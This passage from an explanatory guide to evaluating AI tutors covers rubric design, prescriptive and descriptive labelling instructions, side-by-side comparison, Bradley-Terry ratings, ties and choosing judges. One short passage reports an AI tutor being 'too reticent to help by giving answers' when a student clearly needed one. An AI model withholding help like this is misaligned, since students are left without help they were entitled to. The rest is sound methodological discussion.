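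The agreement figures for MRBench also need care, because two papers describe one of them differently. Maurya and colleagues report a kappa (a similar statistic) of 0.65 for the eight-dialogue pilot and 0.71 for 40 later dialogues that two judges each labelled. Kochmar and colleagues say the 0.65 came from 200 double-labelled dialogues. In a separate check they report, all six organisers of the contest labelled 83 replies and reached 0.64 before discussing their differences. That last figure is probably the best guide to how closely careful judges can agree when using these criteria, though the organisers included all four people who devised them.

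### Imposing one reading or inviting the judge's own

By writing these rules, the district has chosen to have every judge read the criteria the same way, a choice that many evaluators never notice. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call instructions "prescriptive" if they impose one reading on every judge, and "descriptive" if they invite each judge's own. Which kind is better depends on the purpose. A social media company enforcing a policy needs prescriptive instructions, while a researcher studying how opinions vary needs descriptive ones.

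One experiment compared different instructions by having 60 people, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and got detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question with only a one-sentence definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
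|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The most important result for anyone writing a rubric is that the control group, whose members had a definition to apply, agreed no more than the people who gave their own opinions. Both groups also tended to be divided over the same posts. A one-sentence criterion like "The tutor adapts to the student's level" will probably not make judges agree any more than asking for their own opinions would.

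In their hate speech experiment, Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which earlier judges had split two to one, so an ordinary set of posts would probably have shown a smaller gain. And if the district's rules favoured Mrs Hale's view of teaching, Mr Brandt could follow them perfectly and still think the result was nonsense.

The meaning of a disagreement also depends on whether the instructions are prescriptive or descriptive. Under prescriptive instructions, a disagreement is a fault to fix, because either a judge misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap. If the instructions are descriptive, the disagreement may be what the evaluator wanted to find, but it could also come from carelessness, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which. An evaluator who hasn't decided which kind of instructions to give can't interpret the disagreement.

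Prescriptive rules are visible to everyone, so a parent who thinks tutors should explain more can object to a particular line in the district's rubric. But a few people may write their own taste into the rules, so the district should include teachers like Mrs Hale and teachers like Mr Brandt when it writes them. Descriptive questions don't require people to agree on rules first, but Röttger and colleagues warn that a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of judges for each item, so a district with six judges will learn only those judges' opinions.

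For the purchase, the district can use both prescriptive criteria and questions that ask for an opinion, as long as it keeps them separate. The criteria about what the tutor does should be prescriptive. The form can end with a question that openly asks for the teacher's own view: "Would you be happy for your students to use this tutor, and why?"

### The same reply under four rubrics

Real rubrics differ a good deal in how much they leave to the judge. Four of them have a line about giving away the answer. Applying each line to what Mr Brandt would have told the student, that 1/2 is the same as 3/6, helps show the difference.

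| Rubric | What the judge scores | Possible answers | Its words on giving the answer | Mr Brandt's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRBench (Maurya and colleagues) | One reply, on eight criteria | Three labels for each | "Does the tutor reveal the final answer (whether correct or not)?" | No, so it passes |
| *LearnLM* | A whole conversation, on 29 statements | Seven points, or not applicable | "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly." | Depends on the judge |
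| *TutorBench* | One reply, on 3 to 39 criteria written for it | Pass or fail | "The response reveals the final answer (2.74) directly" | Passes, if the criterion names 5/6 |
| *EduFair-Bench* | Every tutor turn, on five criteria | Two, plus not applicable for some | "directly states (part of) the final answer or a key intermediate result" | Fails |

Three of these four lines are precise enough for judges to agree on, but they differ from one another. A tutor that worked like Mr Brandt would be rated as withholding answers on MRBench and as giving them away on *EduFair-Bench*. When a company advertises that its tutor "rarely gives away answers", a buyer should ask what rule it used to decide what counts as giving one away.

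MRBench also separates what happened from whether it was good. The judge records only whether the tutor revealed the answer, and a separate column in the rubric lists "no" as the desired label. Another school could decide that revealing the answer is fine in revision sessions and recalculate the scores from the same labels, without anyone rereading the replies. The words "too quickly" in *LearnLM* combine the fact and the verdict, so nobody can separate them afterwards. But the fact alone may not be very useful, because the district wants to know how often a tutor revealed an answer when it shouldn't have, and somebody has to make that judgement.

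### One overall score or several criteria

A single overall score is quick to give and lets a judge consider things the rubric leaves out, but it can hide large differences between tutors. On MRBench, judges gave the top label for guidance to 76% of replies from GPT-4 and 77% from Llama-3.1-405B, both now old models. For making clear what the student should do next, 46% of GPT-4's replies and 74% of Llama's earned the top label. GPT-4 revealed the answer in about 47% of its replies, often with a useful explanation, and then left the student with nothing to do.

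Splitting a criterion is worthwhile when a reply can pass one half and fail the other. Maurya and colleagues cite a tutor who writes only "24 × 10 = ?", which gives the student a task but no guidance. *EduFair-Bench* kept two similar criteria apart because a pilot showed that they varied independently. A tutor can, for example, break a problem into steps and then do the steps itself. It merged two other criteria from MRBench, identifying a mistake and locating it, because a tutor needs both to give a targeted reply. None of the four judges in MRBench's pilot had found any of the eight criteria redundant, so a pilot won't necessarily reveal an overlap.

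Some criteria are clear but no longer useful. In MRBench, the labels for tone are "encouraging", "neutral" and "offensive", and the judges found no offensive replies from any tutor, human or machine. Kochmar and colleagues left out whether a reply sounds human, because recent models nearly always do. If both of the district's tutors pass a criterion every time, judging it takes effort without helping to show which tutor is better. A rare but serious fault, such as insulting a child, is still worth checking for even if it never turns up.

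If the district wants a total at the end, it has to decide how much each criterion counts. In *TutorBench*, experts gave each criterion a weight: 5 if it is critical, 1 if it isn't, and −5 for something the tutor must not do. The score for a reply is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion *i* and $r_i$ is 1 if the reply fits its description and 0 if not. The paper's example is a hint for a student calculating a standard deviation. It has a criterion worth 5 for explaining the square root, one worth 1 for clear formatting, and one worth −5 for revealing the answer, 2.74. If those were the only three, a reply that explained the square root in a clear format would score 6/6, or 100%. The same reply with "2.74" at the end would score (5 + 1 − 5)/6, or 17%. Whoever chose those weights had a firm opinion about giving answers away,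 and a total conceals that opinion much better than a list of separate results does. The district should set its weights before scoring and publish the separate results beside the total.

### Two points, three or seven

A yes-or-no scale is the easiest to define because it has only one boundary, but it forces judges to put a half-decent reply on one side or the other. A middle point gives such replies a place but creates a second boundary, and judges need a rule for each.

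The results can depend heavily on what happens to the middle. Bhattacharyya, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *LexiLogic at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, one of the entries in the contest that Kochmar and colleagues ran, counted the labels on replies to 250 dialogues. These are the counts for whether the tutor identified the student's mistake:

| Tutor | Yes | To some extent | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 234 | 1 | 15 |
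| Human expert | 188 | 47 | 15 |

GPT-4 outscores the human expert by 94% to 75% if only "yes" counts as success, but they tie at 235 out of 250 if "to some extent" also counts. Kochmar and colleagues scored the contest entries both ways. Either method is defensible, but a district that chose between them after seeing the counts could pick the result it preferred. Perhaps the human tutors more often hinted at a mistake without naming it. If so, a district would want to know that, and hinting deserves its own criterion.

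Judges used the middle label for about 7% of replies on that criterion, but for 20% on guidance. The middle label for guidance covers replies that are incomplete, partly wrong or even completely wrong, which is why the tutor who offered a wrong price for the apples got "to some extent". A tutor that misleads the student therefore gets a better label than one that says nothing useful, and counts as a success if the evaluator merges the top two labels. Replies given a middle label tend to have nothing in common except that they are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. If the district uses a middle label, it should define exactly which replies belong there and have a separate criterion for false information.

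A seven-point scale like the one in *LearnLM* can capture small differences in qualities that come in degrees, such as how encouraging a tutor is. But nobody has defined the line between "somewhat agree" and "agree", so each judge decides where it falls. Google could tolerate this because it had more than 10,000 assessments and a statistical model that allowed for differences between reviewers. With only six teachers, one who never goes above "somewhat agree" could noticeably shift the average. The district should use yes-or-no questions for what the tutor did and reserve a longer scale for the teachers' own opinions at the end.

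### One rubric for everything or criteria for each scenario

*TutorBench* shows how far an evaluator can go in the other direction from a general rubric. Experts wrote a model reply for each sample and then drew up criteria from it, 15,220 in all. A judge doesn't have to decide whether an explanation is "clear and relevant", only whether it says that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units. This should make judging easier, although the experts still agreed only 75% of the time on average. (That is a plain rate of agreement, with no correction for chance, so it isn't comparable with the alphas from *EduFair-Bench*.)

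Such criteria also depend on a good reply looking something like the model reply. OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT meant for learning, scored about 47% on *TutorBench*, while the GPT-5 model without it scored 55%. The paper gives two reasons. Study mode's replies were shorter and met fewer criteria even when they were complete. It also tended to give part of an explanation and then ask the student a question, and it got no credit for what it might have said in its next turn. The paper accepts that the test is unsuitable for partial replies and left study mode off the main ranking for this reason. The district is scoring whole conversations, which can go in many directions, so writing a complete set of criteria in advance would be close to impossible.

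A compromise is to keep one rubric and add a short note to each scenario. For 1/2 + 1/3, the note would list the final answer (5/6), the key steps (finding a common denominator and rewriting the fractions as 3/6 and 2/6), and the student's mistake (adding the tops and the bottoms). Judges then apply the same rule to every scenario without having to work out what counts as "the answer" or "a step". A maths teacher can write the note in a few minutes, and another should check it.

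### Do precise criteria measure less?

Teachers often object that judges agree on precise criteria because the criteria leave out whatever is hard to judge, which is usually the part that matters. For example, judges would agree closely on how many question marks a tutor used, but that count wouldn't show whether the questions helped the student.

*EduFair-Bench* defines good corrective tone as "neither discouraging nor falsely validating", but the rule its judges actually followed only guards against discouragement. A correction passes if it has some softening, such as "not quite" or a word of praise, and fails if it is a bare "No" or "That's wrong". A tutor that tells a student her badly wrong answer is "almost" right would pass. The judges agreed perfectly on tone, likely in part because they never had to decide whether the praise was deserved.

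"Do not give the answer" is a more serious case because the rule can reward bad teaching. Maurya and colleagues justify it by saying that most of their dialogues are short and the mistakes come early in the student's solution. The rule makes sense for such dialogues because the student has only just gone wrong and a hint may be enough. It makes less sense when a student has tried three times and is close to tears, and it doesn't make sense when she needs a fact she can't work out, such as what the word "denominator" means. One of the people who played students for *LearnLM* complained that it was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed one. That reticence would have counted as a strength under a rubric that only penalised revealing the answer.

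*LearnLM* deals with this by pairing the statement about giving answers too quickly with another, that the tutor "does not withhold information unproductively". Together they cover both faults, but neither says when "quickly" becomes "unproductively", so Mrs Hale and Mr Brandt would be back where they started. A better answer is to make the criterion conditional on the situation:

- If the student hasn't yet tried the step, or has been stuck only once, the tutor should not do the step for her.
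- If she has been stuck in two messages in a row, the tutor should show her how to do a step. Holding it back counts against the tutor.
- If she needs a fact or a definition that she couldn't work out, write "n/a". The tutor may simply tell her.

Under this rule, Mr Brandt's "1/2 is the same as 3/6" would be a fault as a reply to the student's first mistake but right after "idk". Tutor A fails because it answered with another question after two stuck messages in a row, "so what do I do?" and "idk". The criterion now measures more than "do not give the answer" did, and two teachers can still apply it without guessing.

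Mrs Hale may say that two stuck messages is too soon and that she would wait for three. The choice of two is arbitrary, but the teachers can openly agree on a number once. Before, each judge would have used their own number and perhaps changed it from one day to the next. If the judges mark every stuck message, the district can recalculate the scores with three and see whether the same tutor, A or B, still wins.

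The condition should be something visible in the transcript, such as the number of stuck messages. "If the student needs the answer" would be closer to what the district cares about, but the maths teachers behind Ai2's TutorMoments agreed unanimously on what a moment called for only about two-thirds of the time. Counting stuck messages is cruder and will sometimes be wrong, because a student may type "idk" out of boredom or politely say "ok" while completely lost. Schools also differ in what they want. The *LearnLM* team asked schools and companies how a tutor should behave, and concluded that the right behaviour in one setting could contradict the right behaviour in another, and that the teacher or developer should specify it. A condition in the rubric can refer to those instructions, so that a tutor told never to reveal answers in a practice test doesn't lose marks for obeying.

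The objection justifies looking for what a rule has left out, but not going back to "adapts to the student's level". That line seems to cover more, but the district can't tell which part of it each judge has scored. The district can use the open question at the end of the form to check for omissions. If tutor A wins on most of the criteria but the teachers keep writing that they would rather their students used B, the rubric is probably missing something, and the district can look for it in the teachers' reasons. The district should report the mismatch as it stands and save the new criterion for the next evaluation.

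## Scoring each tutor alone or comparing two side by side

Once the district has written its criteria, it can ask Mrs Hale to score one conversation at a time, which is called absolute scoring. Or it can give her a match-up, which is two conversations on the same scenario, one with each tutor, and ask her which is better. This is called comparative judgement.

### What each format is good for

Absolute scores show which criteria a tutor meets, even when there is no other tutor to compare it with. Shin and colleagues found that the C++ tutor in their study had most trouble with diagnosis, meaning noticing and locating the student's mistake, which is a finding a developer can act on. A school can also compare absolute scores with a standard, which it can't do with a ranking. On the *TutorBench* leaderboard published by Scale Labs, the top model, Muse Spark, scores about 69%. A buyer who saw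 only the ranking wouldn't know that it missed almost a third of the marks.

The main weakness of absolute scores is that they depend partly on how strict the judge is. This matters little if every teacher scores both tutors equally often, but Shin and colleagues note that evaluators often save money by giving different judges different items. If Mrs Hale gives most conversations a 4 and scores only tutor A's, while Mr Brandt gives most a 3 and scores only tutor B's, A will average about a point higher even if the tutors are equally good. A statistical correction can reduce this problem.

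Comparative judgement deals with severity more directly. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) quotes the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt, who argued that when judges compare two performances, their own standard "cancels out". A strict teacher may think both tutors poor and a lenient one may think both good, but they can still agree on which is better. Pollitt also pointed out that a judge who scores one piece of work alone is really comparing it with others from memory. One judge may be thinking of the best human tutor she ever worked with, while another remembers last year's software.

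Only severity cancels out, though. Mr Brandt's preference for worked examples will still lead him to choose B.

Comparisons are also better at picking up small differences. Two decent conversations may both get a 4, yet a teacher who reads them together can often say which she prefers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested this with two AI judges and 300 situations in which someone wanted advice. The judges agreed on which of two replies was better 88% of the time when they compared them directly, but 75% of the time when the researchers worked out the order from separate scores. This advantage applied to particular qualities of the advice. Separate scores for overall quality were already much more consistent, so comparing may not always help the district. The study also used AI judges to rate advice, so its results may not carry over to teachers reading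 lessons.

A side-by-side comparison gives only a relative result. If A beats B in 90% of match-ups, A may be excellent, or both may be poor. A mixed format avoids this problem. In *ConvoLearn* (2026), 31 teachers saw dialogues from three unnamed tutors together but rated each from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 3.82, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.56, and a small model trained for the study averaged 3.49. These ratings rank the tutors and also show that all three averaged below 4.

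### Turning wins into strengths

With two tutors, the share of match-ups that each one wins is the result, and nobody needs a model. With three or more, evaluators usually want a single ranking, and most of them get it from the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each tutor a number for its strength. If A's strength is *a* and B's is *b*, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Two equally strong tutors each win half the time. The difference in strength between two tutors is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If A beats B in 70% of match-ups, the odds are 7 to 3, so A is ln(7/3) = 0.847 stronger. If B beats a third tutor, C, in 60% of match-ups, B is ln(6/4) = 0.405 stronger than C. The model places all three tutors on one scale, so the differences add up. A should be about 1.25 stronger than C and beat it in about 78% of match-ups.

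The district can check that prediction by running A against C. Suppose A wins only 45% of the match-ups. If each pair of tutors had 100 match-ups, chance could easily produce a 13-point gap from the predicted 78%, but it is very unlikely to produce a 33-point gap. The district should then check whether it used the same judges and the same kinds of scenario for every pair. If it did, the three tutors probably can't be placed on a single scale.

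This can happen even when every judge is perfectly consistent. A panel might have three equal groups of judges, who rank the tutors A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B in two-thirds of match-ups and B beats C in two-thirds, so the model predicts that A will beat C in 80%, but A beats C in only one-third. When the model is fitted to all the results, it gives the three tutors equal strength, although no judge thinks they are equal. A school whose teachers mostly belong to one group would find that group's ranking much more useful than the combined result.

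The estimates also need enough comparisons linking the tutors. If A has been compared only with B, and C only with D, there is no way to calculate whether A is better than C. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, warn that strength estimates become unstable when comparisons are few or poorly connected. They favour a Bayesian version, which starts from a mild assumption about how far apart the strengths are likely to be and reports the uncertainty in each estimate.

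In arenas, people choose between anonymous chatbots, as educators did with tutors in 2025. Arenas often publish Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, so a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. In the original system, the winner of each match takes points from the loser, and more if the win was a surprise, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the matches. That suits chess players, who improve or decline, but for a fixed version of a tutor it is better to fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once. Either way, only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every tutor's rating would leave every prediction the same.

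### Ties

Suppose A wins 42 of 100 match-ups, B wins 18, and the judges call 40 a tie. The district could report this in at least three ways:

| What happens to the 40 ties | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 42 of 60, or 70% | 18 of 60, or 30% |
| Counted, but not as wins | 42 of 100, or 42% | 18 of 100, or 18% |
| Counted as half a win for each | 62 of 100, or 62% | 38 of 100, or 38% |

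A's salesman will say that teachers preferred A 70% of the time, leaving out ties, and B's will say from the same data that most teachers didn't prefer A. The 70% figure would be the same if A had won 70 match-ups and lost 30 with no ties, but that would be much stronger evidence that the choice matters. The district should publish the number of wins for A, wins for B and ties. If it needs one number, counting each tie as half a win for each tutor is reasonable, since it keeps the ties in and favours neither tutor.

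Some evaluators ask judges to pick a winner every time. This eliminates recorded ties, but a judge who sees no difference still has to choose somehow. If she guesses at random, the result will be close to 62%. If she picks the longer conversation, the district will be measuring length in those comparisons instead of tutoring quality.

Shi and colleagues compare every tutor with the same reference, the original tutor's replies, and report win rates. This makes it easy to add new tutors later. But if only wins count, a tutor that ties with an excellent reference reply every time scores 0%, so readers need to know how good the reference replies are and how ties were counted.

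It also helps to let judges mark a tie as "equally good" or "equally poor." The difference matters to a district that is about to spend money, and offering both options adds no work for the judge.

### How much better?

On a graded scale, the judge rates how strongly they prefer one tutor, for example from −3 (B is much better) to +3 (A is much better). This distinguishes strong preferences from slight ones, but the average can hide disagreement. If twelve teachers all answer +1, the average is +1 and everyone slightly prefers A. If eight answer +3 and four answer −3, the average is still +1, but a third of the teachers think B is much better. The district would want to know which students those four teach.

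Averaging the ratings can reverse the result. If seven teachers answer +1 and five answer −3, A wins most of the match-ups but the average favours B. A graded scale also reintroduces something like rater severity, because some people say "much better" far more readily than others. The 31% average preference strength that *LearnLM* reported over GPT-4o is an average on a scale of this sort, not the share of match-ups that LearnLM won.

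### Two early contests

The first attempts to rank chatbots as teachers compared replies side by side. For the AI Teacher Test, Tack and Piech took 52 moments from online English lessons and collected three replies to each: the human teacher's, one from Blender (a chatbot built for general conversation) and one from GPT-3. Judges recruited online saw two of the three and decided which was more likely to come from a teacher, which showed more understanding of the student, and which helped the student more. They could also answer "I cannot tell", and the researchers settled those cases at random. The final dataset contained 4,782 comparisons from 113 people.

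The human teacher won on all three questions. On helping the student, Blender was 0.75 below the teacher in Bradley-Terry strength and GPT-3 was 0.93 below. These gaps imply that the teacher's reply would beat Blender's about 68% of the time and GPT-3's about 72%. The two chatbots weren't clearly different.

The test could rank the three teachers overall, but the results for individual replies were much less certain. Each pair averaged about 11 evaluations, and even for the human teacher's helpfulness, only 14% of replies had a strength clearly above or below zero.

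Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In one lesson, the teacher wanted a noun to finish the phrase "there is a lot of", and the student offered "excitement". The teacher said "ok good!" and set another sentence with the same gap, this time about coronavirus. Blender praised the word and asked for more. The judges thought Blender's reply far more helpful, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89% of the time. They may have been right, but the teacher could have wanted a word for a less cheerful situation, and the judges saw only a short snippet of the lesson.

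The BEA 2023 shared task ran the test as a competition. Eight teams entered systems, and Tack and colleagues had 298 judges who worked in education and training compare replies from the best three systems and the human teacher. Each of the 273 lesson snippets had six possible pairs of replies, and three judges compared each pair, for a total of 4,914 evaluations. The judges answered the same three questions but had to choose A or B every time.

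The organisers chose the three finalists with automatic measures because having people judge every entry would have taken too long. Comparing all ten leaderboard entries and the human teacher, 11 in total, would have meant 55 pairs per snippet and 45,045 evaluations under the same design. But the automatic measures assessed teaching poorly, so a better tutor may have been eliminated before any person read its replies.

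NAISTeacher, which used GPT-3.5, came first on all three questions. The human teacher ranked below all three systems, although human teachers had won the year before. Tack and colleagues suggest that the change of judges might explain the drop. Any native English speaker could judge the 2022 test, but the 2023 judges worked in education, and some complained about the teacher's typos and missing capitals. That is plausible, but the systems had changed too, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote much better than Blender. Rankings can't separate the two explanations, because a teacher can fall from first to last without teaching any worse if the competition improves.

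If the judges in both years had also scored the replies against fixed criteria, it would have been easier to see what had changed. Kochmar and colleagues switched to fixed criteria for the 2025 contest.

### The dispute over comparative judgement in schools

Tack and Piech justified their method partly by its record in educational assessment, where teachers have long compared pupils' work instead of marking it. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927, and software later made the method practical on a large scale. Kimbell describes a 2009 trial in which 28 judges ranked 357 design portfolios by making 3,416 comparisons, under 6% of the possible pairs. The ranking had a reported reliability of 0.95.

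That figure is the scale separation reliability, which Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, define as

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here *SD* is the standard deviation of the estimated strengths, and *MSE* is the average squared error in those estimates. In the portfolio trial, *SD* was about 4.45 times the typical error, so the reliability was about 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95.

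The trial used adaptive pairing, in which software chose each new pair according to earlier results. Judges learn little by comparing an excellent portfolio with a very poor one, so the software looked for pairs that were closer in quality. This saves a lot of work, but simulations in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed that it can also inflate the reliability figure, which could exceed 0.8 even when the results were random.

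Suppose, for example, that the judges toss a coin for every pair of essays. Half the essays win their first comparison, and the software pairs these winners with each other. Half of them win again and now appear to have beaten strong opponents, though those opponents had also won only by luck. The estimated strengths spread out, and the formula treats the spread as real differences between the essays. With random pairing, lucky essays would keep being paired with unlucky ones and losing half the time, which would bring the estimates back together.

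In real studies, separate panels did not always agree as closely as the reported reliability suggested. Kimbell reports two mathematics studies in which separate panels ranked the same work and their rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of about 0.9. But when two panels ranked essays for the International Baccalaureate, the reported reliability was 0.95 and the correlation only 0.64. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and found an average reliability of 0.92 in adaptive sessions and 0.85 in non-adaptive ones with similar numbers of comparisons per item.

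The developers accepted the criticism. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one company made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped work on its own adaptive scheme. Kimbell says Bramley and the developers agreed to fix the problem by keeping paired items further apart in estimated strength and running at least 15 rounds before trusting the figure. Bramley still wondered whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairing gives a safe answer a little later. Researchers still use and develop adaptive pairing. *Howzat?* (2024) used it to have educators rank hints from people and AI systems for beginner programmers, and Wheadon co-wrote Jayasinghe and colleagues' 2026 paper, which proposes new ways of choosing pairs and a different reliability measure.

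Comparative judgement can still be reliable despite this criticism. In Kinnear and colleagues' non-adaptive data, when half a panel had a reliability above 0.8, its scores correlated above 0.7 with the other half's in 32 of 35 cases. But anyone reading a high figure should ask how the evaluator chose the pairs and whether a second panel got the same order. No More Marking's guidance page, *Reliability*, calls the usual figure "contentious and arguably opaque" and recommends also reporting the agreement between two independent groups.

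The district has only two tutors, so there is only one possible pair and adaptive pairing of tutors doesn't apply. It should still be wary of borrowing those reliability figures. Portfolios usually range from very weak to very good, and that wide spread raises reliability. Two competent tutors may be much closer in quality, so a method that sorts 357 portfolios well could still fail to separate them clearly.

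### What the district should do with A and B

The district should have the same teachers use both formats. Each teacher reads one conversation from a match-up and answers the yes-or-no criteria for it, then does the same for the other. She then says which tutor she would rather her students had used, choosing from "A", "B", "equally good" and "equally poor", and gives a reason. This choice comes last because a teacher who made it first might adjust her other answers to suit her favourite. With only a handful of teachers, the district should leave out the graded scale.

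*EducationQ* (2025) combined the formats in a similar way. Seven educators and one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of dialogues, each with one in which the simulated student's test results had improved and one in which they hadn't. They also rated the dialogues out of 10. Those with improvement averaged 7.38 and the others 6.41, so the judges still found the weaker dialogues decent, which preferences alone wouldn't have shown.

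Reading two conversations together may still affect the separate scores, since an average tutor looks better beside a bad one. The district can check this by having some teachers score one tutor's conversations without seeing the other tutor's. If A scores lower when teachers see it alone, the district should use the lower scores to decide whether A is good enough.

The district should also decide what "good enough" means before the judging starts. For example, it might require the tutor to show a student how to do a step at least 80% of the time when she has been stuck in two messages in a row. Suppose A does so 60% of the time and B 45%, and A wins 42 match-ups, loses 18 and ties 40. A is the better tutor on this evidence, but neither is good enough to buy. If both had met the standard, the match-ups could reasonably decide the purchase, though the 40 ties would be a reason not to pay much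 extra for A.

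## Choosing and training the judges

So far the district's judges have been whichever teachers were available. A different group might have judged the same conversations differently, so the district should choose judges to suit its claim and then check that each can use the rubric.

### What each kind of judge can see

| Judges | What they are well placed to see | A claim their scores could support |
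|---|---|---|
| Subject teachers | Whether the maths is right and suits the age group | "Maths teachers thought A taught fractions better" |
| Experienced human tutors | Whether the tutor responded well to one student, message by message | "Human tutors thought A handled stuck students better" |
| Learning researchers | Whether the tutor used a technique that research has defined, such as scaffolding | "A scaffolds more often than B" |
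| Crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online) | Whether a reply is clear and polite | "Adults found A's replies easier to read" |
| Students | Whether they felt lost, bored or keen to continue | "Students preferred using A" |

None of these claims covers whether students learned more, which needs other evidence. A ten-year-old can say that she felt lost but may not notice that an explanation was wrong. For a claim about teaching fractions, the district should mainly use maths teachers as judges, including some who also tutor.

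Crowd workers are quick to recruit, but they may judge a reply more by how it reads than by how it helps the student. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of text evaluation, cites research in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk tended to judge a text more by its form than its content. It also cites work in which non-experts rated language models' writing above people's, although experts could find faults in the same texts. Such judges might give high ratings to a tutor that explains common denominators fluently but wrongly.

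Some of these mistakes may come from carelessness instead of a lack of expertise. In *RoFT* (2020), 200 crowd workers looked for the sentence where a text switched from human to machine writing. One item in ten stated which answer to choose, and about 25% of the workers failed this check. Dropping those workers left 1,848 of the 3,244 annotations. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) reports similar trouble with workers who looked for errors in computer-written texts. It stopped when the researchers accepted only workers with the platform's "masters" status and a US bachelor's degree.

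Experts aren't always better, either. In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington (2010) had 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers and 181 undergraduates mark parts of GCSE English exams, which students in England usually take at 16. The groups were equally accurate overall. Examiners were more consistent than undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. Exam markers follow a mark scheme, so this result probably applies better to the district's yes-or-no criteria than to its open question about which tutor a teacher would want.

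Some qualities are also harder to judge than others. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026), undergraduate and PhD-student tutors rated replies to children's maths mistakes. Six tutors rated each reply. The reliability of their average scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for usefulness but only about 0.6 for how human the reply sounded.

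Judges from different backgrounds can disagree even when they share a rubric. *Observing Classroom Interactions At Scale* (Vitiello, Bassok and colleagues, 2019) compared local observers with a research team that used the same instrument in the same 85 preschool classrooms. The two teams' scores correlated at only 0.19 to 0.40. Both teams' scores predicted children's gains, though in different patterns, so the low correlations don't show that the local observers were wrong. But the district should say whose judgement it is reporting.

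### The arena for learning

In May 2025, Google's LearnLM team had two groups of educators judge the same conversations, and the groups disagreed. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app. Newer models have replaced all five, and Google was testing its own product against its competitors', but the disagreement between the judges is still useful to anyone choosing a panel.

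In the first stage, 189 educators played students in 49 scenarios. In each of 1,333 match-ups, an educator talked to two unnamed models in turn, producing 2,666 conversations in total. In the second stage, 206 educators and other experts on teaching read the transcripts and gave 4,306 assessments, about 3.2 for each match-up. They scored each conversation on 25 statements about good teaching before saying which tutor they preferred.

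When asked which tutor "demonstrated better tutoring", the reviewers chose Gemini over GPT-4o in 81.8% of match-ups, over o3 in 74.2%, over Claude in 71.3% and over ChatGPT-4o in 61.0%, excluding ties. The role-players and the reviewers also answered a question about the student's learning goal. The role-players ranked Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally, while the reviewers ranked Gemini first, preferring it in 73.2% of its match-ups, again excluding ties.

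The LearnLM team's explanation is that students often like help that isn't good teaching. One educator said they would have loved ChatGPT-4o "as a lazy student" but thought it "not good at all" as a tutor. Other role-players said they had got an essay or an answer out of a model with little effort. The explanation is plausible, but both groups were educators, so the tie shows at most what teachers think when pretending to be students.

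The role-players also had to wait for replies, whereas the reviewers read finished transcripts and so couldn't have been annoyed by delays. Several role-players complained about one model's delays, which one of them put at ten minutes. The paper omits the model's name from these complaints, but elsewhere it prints some of the other comments about the same model and names it as Gemini. At least one role-player preferred ChatGPT-4o because Gemini lagged. Gemini may have lost some of the role-players' votes because it was slow, which has nothing to do with whether students like sound teaching.

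The wording of the questions differed too. Role-players chose the conversation in which they were "better able to achieve" their learning goal, while reviewers chose the tutor that "better helped the student" achieve it. Suppose a student wants to finish an essay and the tutor writes it for her. She might say she achieved her goal, while a reviewer might say the tutor hadn't helped her learn. One person could give both answers without changing her mind about the teaching.

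Unlike the role-players, the reviewers had also just filled in the 25 statements, one of which was that the tutor "does not give away answers too quickly", so they had more reason to be thinking about that fault when they chose. Some reviewers also marked a tutor down for ignoring the developer's instructions, which is a different complaint from failing to help the student.

The LearnLM study of 2024 also found a similar gap between role-players and readers, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But that study used the same design, comparing people who took part with people who read, so it can't show which difference between the groups explains the gap. A better test would be to have some role-players read their own transcripts a few weeks later and answer the reviewers' question. Some reviewers could also state their preference before seeing the rubric. If the district wants to know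 what students like, asking them would be simpler.

### From screening to the midpoint check

The district should invite more teachers than it needs. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of an AI tutor's teaching plans, invited 51 educators, and 31 completed both rounds of scoring. At that rate, the district would need to invite ten teachers to get six.

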